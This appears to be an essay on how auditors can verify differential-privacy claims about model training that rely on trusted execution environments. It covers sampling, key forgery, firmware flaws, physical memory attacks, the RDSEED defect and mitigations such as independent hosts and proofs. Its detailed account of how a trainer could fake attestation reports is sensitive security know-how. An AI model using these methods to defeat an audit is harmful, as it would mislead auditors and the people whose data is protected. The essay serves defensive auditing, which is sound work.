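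Accumulated noise is only a rough guide to a model's accuracy. At ε ≈ 4.3, the correlated method adds about ten times as much noise in a single round as sampling does, and its accumulated noise falls below sampling's only after about 200 rounds. Sampling may therefore work better for short runs or for training methods that react strongly to individual updates. The calculation also depends on many people taking part, with long gaps between each person's contributions. With a small dataset and many passes, each person takes part more often and the participation limit gives weaker protection.

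Sampling is most attractive when a company trains on data it already holds and can draw proper random batches. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) uses both amplification by sampling and correlated noise in centralised training. For federated training, it describes the version without amplification as the state of the art.

Daly and colleagues would also like to add sampling to their system, because it would lower the privacy loss without adding noise. They suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably, or having the program fetch more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some of them. If it fetched 65,000 and used a random 6,500, the operator would know only that each upload had a one-in-ten chance of being used. The program would have to read ten times as much data as it used, and it would also have to avoid revealing through its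 later behaviour which uploads it had used.

A program can combine sampling with a participation limit by dividing the uploads into fixed groups, taking the groups in turn, and drawing a random sample from the current group in each round, so that nobody takes part more often than their group comes up. The trainer could report a smaller ε that relies on the secret sample and a larger one that relies only on the limit. The larger ε would still hold if the sample leaked or an auditor found that the trainer had chosen the batch seed.

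## When the trainer owns the attested hardware

In Google's federated system, one company wants the phones' data, writes the programs that process it and runs the machines that attest to those programs. Any trainer with its own data centre is in the same position. Manufacturers designed attestation for a different situation. AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP describes cloud customers who want to protect their virtual machines from the cloud's administrators. The customer chooses the program and checks the attestation report, and the cloud provider has little to gain from attacking its customers.

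In an audit, the trainer may be both the host and the author of the program. AMD's threat model treats the virtual machine as fully trusted, but an auditor has no reason to trust what the trainer put in it. The trainer also gains directly from a false report, because it can advertise a small ε without the loss of accuracy that comes with achieving one.

For a company that trains on its own data, the valuable secrets in the TEE are the keys that sign reports and certificates. With the right key, the company could train however it liked on ordinary computers, then sign a certificate stating that it trained once, on the declared dataset, with Poisson sampling. It could also use ordinary software to answer the auditor's challenge and accept the auditor's random number, so the protection against seed grinding would fail.

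### The manufacturer's key

An auditor accepts a report because the manufacturer vouches for the key that signed it. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new key, could produce valid reports for any program without the chip.

A trainer trying to fake a sampling claim this way would need the manufacturer's help, a stolen certifying key, or a key extracted from a chip. Few companies could persuade Intel or AMD to help, though a government might. But some trainers make their own chips. Google trained VaultGemma on its own TPUs, so if those chips had attested to the run, Google would have been vouching for its own training.

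The auditor can't find out how many keys a manufacturer has certified, but it can ask the trainer to list its processors before the run and reject reports from any others. AMD's signing keys and Intel's platform identifiers make this possible because they are unique to each processor. The trainer could still use a key taken from a listed machine, but not one from any other machine.

### Firmware versions and revocation

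AMD's signing key also depends on the firmware version, so a machine with old firmware can't sign a report as if its firmware were updated. This matters when the old firmware has a flaw. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, a flaw in AMD's server processors let a malicious host forge SEV-SNP reports until it installed updated firmware. A trainer that owns the machine could put off the update, so the auditor has to set a minimum firmware version.

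Researchers told AMD about this flaw in August 2025, and AMD published its guidance in April 2026. A certificate from the months between could have passed every check an auditor then knew to make. Auditors should recheck old certificates when a manufacturer announces a flaw. A certificate that the trainer entered in a public log before the announcement deserves more trust than one that first appears afterwards, because fewer people knew about the flaw at the time.

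An auditor who checks only the boot loader's version number could accept a machine that lacks a security fix. AMD's bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor, which signs the attestation reports. AMD considered this outside its threat model but released fixes for its server processors eight or nine months before the bulletin. For the EPYC 7003 family, the update left the boot loader's version number unchanged, and the bulletin lists a separate status bit for the fix.

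Manufacturers can also revoke a key, but only if they know it has leaked. A trainer that had taken a key for its own use would have a strong reason not to tell them.

### Physical custody

Software flaws usually get fixed, but the manufacturers promise much less protection against someone who can open the machine. The table compares AMD's white paper, a technical paper from Intel (2026), and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), which describes NVIDIA's protections.

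| Hardware | Physical attacks that the protection covers | Physical attacks that it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Examining memory chips offline | Attacks on the memory connection while the virtual machine is running |
| Intel SGX and TDX | Reading memory, in part; changing memory, in part and in only one of two modes | Restoring old memory contents; changing memory in the other mode |
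| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | "Basic" attacks, such as recording traffic between the CPU and the GPU | "Sophisticated" attacks |

All three gaps on Intel's list matter for sampling. Someone who can read the memory may learn the seed or a signing key that the program created. Someone who can change it could alter the sampling rate after the launch measurement, and someone who can restore old contents could make the program repeat a step.

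NVIDIA's stated goals include preventing leaks from devices attached to the memory connection. But its GPUs work with a TEE on an Intel or AMD processor, and that processor's manufacturer provides the main memory protection.

In October 2025, researchers showed that physical access was enough to break the protection of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and with it NVIDIA GPU attestation, SecurityWeek reported. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists several generations of Xeon processors up to Xeon 6 and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no fix. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin about another attack that requires motherboard access.

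These answers are consistent with what the companies had promised, and they are reasonable for a cloud customer whose host guards the building. An auditor has to read them differently when the trainer owns the machines, because the trainer then has the physical access that the manufacturers' promises don't cover. In 2020, AMD called attacks on a running machine's memory very complex and said they required significant resources. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of recent attack demonstrations at under $1,000.

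To physically attack its own hardware, a company would still need skilled staff willing to take part in a fraud and keep quiet about it. If it holds the data in readable form, it can gain some accuracy more easily by tuning its settings outside the TEE. Physical attacks are a more serious concern when the trainer is a government, or when several hospitals pool their records on a machine whose operator wants to read them.

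### The auditor's reference measurement

The easiest way for a trainer to make a false claim is to persuade the auditor to accept the wrong hash, which requires no attack on the hardware. A cloud customer knows which program it sent to the host, so it can calculate the expected hash itself. An auditor who takes the expected hash from the trainer learns only that the trainer's machine runs the trainer's program. AMD also lets the owner of a virtual machine attach a signed statement of the expected hash, but the auditor can't rely on that signature when the owner is the trainer.

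An auditor who has built the program from source still has to compare every relevant value in the attestation report. On Intel TDX, the initial measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, while separate registers cover the kernel, boot settings and applications. An auditor who compared only the initial measurement would accept any sampler. AMD's SEV-SNP has no comparable registers for software loaded later, so the program measured at launch has to check everything it loads.

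Some cloud platforms add another layer of software beneath the customer's operating system. Rezabek and colleagues note that Microsoft Azure's version was once closed source, so outsiders couldn't calculate its expected hash. Gloria Z mentions that if the trainer can't provide a reproducible build, a service such as GitHub Actions could build the program and sign a statement about the result. The auditor then has to trust that service as well.

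### A weak source of random numbers

A genuine machine running the right program can still produce a bad sample if its random numbers are poor. In October 2025, AMD confirmed a defect in RDSEED, an instruction that programs use to get random numbers from the processor. On Zen 5 processors, the 16-bit and 32-bit forms, but not the 64-bit form, returned zero too often while reporting success. AMD warned that a local attacker might be able to influence the values, and a trainer that owns the machine could be such an attacker.

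AMD's bulletin doesn't give the rate of false zeros. If it were 5%, a program that builds a 64-bit seed from two 32-bit values would get zero for both in about one run in 400. In those runs, anyone who tried zero as the seed could reproduce every batch and all the noise. This would add 0.0025 to δ, more than 20 million times VaultGemma's stated total δ.

A sampler that used RDSEED directly for each record would have a different problem. It would include a record if the random number fell below a threshold, and zero is below any threshold. With q = 0.01, the real sampling rate would be

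0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

For a mechanism with a pure guarantee of ε = 1, the privacy loss after sampling would be about 0.097 instead of 0.017.

AMD has released updates. Programmers can also use the 64-bit form or treat a zero as a failure and try again, and an auditor can check the source code for either workaround. The firmware versions tied to AMD's signing key include the processor's microcode version, so the auditor can also use the report to check whether the trainer installed the microcode update.

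The program makes the seed by combining its own random number with the auditor's random number r. Including r also protects against undiscovered defects. If the processor always contributes zero, the seed equals r, which is still random. If r came from a public beacon, it would still correct the bias, but the sample would not be secret because anyone could learn the seed.

The auditor can also keep r secret by encrypting it so that only the attested program can read it. Several hospitals could each send a secret number in the same way, and the seed would stay secret from outsiders as long as at least one contribution was random and remained secret. This requires only a few messages, but the contributors must not lose or publish their numbers.

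### Taking the machine out of the trainer's hands

Renting the hardware from an independent cloud company largely restores the situation the manufacturers had in mind. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre operator as a disinterested third party, because attacking its own machines would harm its reputation more than it could gain. That argument is weaker if the trainer is the operator's largest customer, and it fails if they are the same company. The trainer also has to pay rent and move its data, and the program must hide its memory accesses if the operator must not learn the sample.

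The auditor then needs evidence that the report came from the rented machine, since an ordinary report doesn't show where the processor is. Rezabek and colleagues link the TEE's report to a signature from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component whose key the cloud company certifies. The two must come from the same machine, so a trainer can't combine a cloud company's signature with a report from a machine on the trainer's own premises. The method can also verify the software that runs the virtual machines if the machine is rented without the cloud's virtualisation layer. The prototype runs on Intel TDX in Google Cloud. Extending it to AMD's hardware would first require measurements of software loaded after launch.

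A simpler check already works for Google Cloud. According to Flashbots, a research company that has added the check to its software, a verifier takes the processor's identifier from an Intel TDX report and looks it up in Google's public registry. Intel is working on a version for any host. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. These checks take little effort, but they help only if the owner is independent of the trainer. If the trainer has its own data centre, the statement would confirm that the trainer owns the machine, which is a problem for the auditor.

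Such a trainer could accept cameras, locked cages and tamper-evident seals instead. These make an attack riskier, but someone has to inspect them and watch the machines for as long as anyone relies on the machines' reports. The trainer could also have taken a key before the auditor arrived, so the auditor could seal new machines before delivery or require a firmware update after sealing. On AMD processors, the update changes the signing key, so a previously stolen key would no longer work unless the trainer had also obtained the secret from which the chip derives its keys. Gloria Z considers physical protections useful against a rogue employee but inadequate for an international treaty.

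### Checking with separate hardware or a proof

Using hardware from two manufacturers protects against one manufacturer's certifying key being leaked or used dishonestly. An Intel machine and an AMD machine could each contribute half of the seed with little extra work. If both also ran the training, the computation would roughly double, and rounding differences would make the results harder to compare. An NVIDIA GPU does not provide an independent check when its attestation depends on the same Intel or AMD processor. Gloria Z adds that relying only on manufacturers from one country may be unacceptable for treaties. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American.

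Adding a machine from a second manufacturer doesn't help if the trainer has physical access to both machines. An independent host should keep the second machine and could use it to repeat randomly chosen steps on encrypted records, much as the TEE does in Ge and colleagues' protocol. This would expose widespread cheating even if the trainer had forged its own reports, but a strict guarantee for every person would still require repeating every step.

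A zero-knowledge proof can cover the seed and the list of records in each batch without relying on a chip manufacturer. The proof leaves out the gradients, so it should take far less computation than a proof of the whole run, especially with balls-and-bins sampling, which needs few random numbers. It restores confidence in the sampling rule and the seed, but a trainer with a stolen signing key could still prove that it had drawn the right batches and then train on different ones.

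The proof is therefore most useful together with the independently hosted machine, which repeats some of the training steps and can check that the trainer used the listed records in them. A trainer willing to rent would probably find it simpler to run everything on an independent host's machines, with a location check and a secret random number from the auditor. A trainer that insists on its own hardware would have to pay for physical inspections and for repeating the work elsewhere.
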